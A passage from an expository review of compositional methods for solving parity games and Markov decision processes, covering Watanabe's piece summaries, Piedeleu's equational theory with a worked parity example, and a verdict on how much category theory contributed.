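3. Ben chooses the exit, but she has seen a 2.

If both exits lead straight back to the entrance, Anna needs the third guarantee, which makes 2 the largest recurring number. If the left exit leads to a win for her and the right exit to a loss, she needs the first guarantee. A small "shortcut" game can replace the piece, however many positions it had. In it, Anna chooses a guarantee and Ben chooses among the exits it allows.

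Any ordinary solver for parity games can find the guarantees. To check whether Anna can leave a piece with one exit with a 2 or better, we connect the exit to the entrance by an arrow with the number 1 and solve the resulting game. If Anna can always leave with a 2 or a 4, the largest recurring number is even and she wins. If Ben can hold her to 0, 1 or 3, the largest recurring number is odd and he wins.

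If a piece has several exits, each needs its own arrow, and the method tries every combination of numbers. An exit can also be a dead end where Anna loses. Including that case, numbers up to 4 give six possibilities per exit, so two exits require 36 tests and ten require about 60 million. The method is therefore useful only for pieces with few exits.

Watanabe acknowledges that solving a complete game this way takes exponential time, although solving it as a whole takes only quasi-polynomial time. The advantage has to come from reusing repeated pieces, as in the MDP experiments. The paper gives a bound on the running time but no measured times.

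### Solving a game with algebra

In 2021, Watanabe and colleagues left open the problem of finding equations that determine when two open parity games are equivalent. Piedeleu gave a finite set of building blocks and equations. The games can be drawn as diagrams or written as formulas:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s ∨ t | Anna chooses s or t |
| s ∧ t | Ben chooses s or t |
| k(t) | pass the number k, then play t |
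| μy.t | play t, and return to its start on reaching y |
| ⊤ and ⊥ | Anna has won, and Anna has lost |

Most of the equations are familiar from ordinary logic, with ∨ as "or" and ∧ as "and". Numbers combine by taking the larger, so 2(1(t)) = 2(t). The parity condition needs only one more equation:

μy.(a ∨ (b ∧ k(y))) = a ∨ b if k is even, and a if k is odd.

On the left, Anna can leave through a or let Ben choose between leaving through b and going round again. If k is even, Ben loses by going round for ever, so he has to leave through b eventually, and Anna can get either a or b. If k is odd, Ben wins by going round for ever, so Anna has to take a.

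As a small example, suppose the token goes round a loop with the numbers 2 and 1, and nobody has a choice:

μy.2(1(y)) = μy.2(y) = μy.(⊥ ∨ (⊤ ∧ 2(y))) = ⊥ ∨ ⊤ = ⊤

So Anna wins. With 3 in place of 2, the same steps give ⊥.

Piedeleu presents a proof that two open games are equivalent exactly when these equations can turn one into the other. But the parity equation doesn't quite fit the paper's definition of equivalence, which counts every result Ben can bring about. When k is 2, Ben could go round once and then leave through b, having seen a 2, but the right side doesn't include this result. Seeing a 2 never helps Ben, so the discrepancy disappears under Watanabe's ranking and doesn't affect who wins a complete game.

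The equations let someone check a solution one small step at a time, but they don't make solving faster. Piedeleu's general procedure can need exponential space.

### Verdict

This work meets the fourth criterion for insight more clearly than anything else in this history, because it includes timings against a rival tool, PRISM. On models with enough repetition, it solves in seconds what PRISM can't solve in twenty minutes. It also meets the second criterion, since the summary of a piece is enough to work out that piece's effect in any larger model of the same kind.

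It is less clear how much credit category theory deserves. Watanabe and colleagues say it guided their choice of summaries. But the 2024 paper on MDPs, which Watanabe wrote with a mostly different group, doesn't use category theory in its definitions or proofs, so people can use the method without it.

The summaries can be short because the rules and aims are fixed. Anna always wants even numbers, Ben always wants odd ones, and the robot only needs to know how good each exit is. An open game, by contrast, has to allow for any payoffs its surroundings might produce, and for players whose interests partly agree. The summaries can also be short because the token or robot is in only one part of the system at a time. Watanabe and colleagues expect parts that run simultaneously to need much larger summaries, so the method doesn't yet cover agents that act at the same time in different parts of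 a system.
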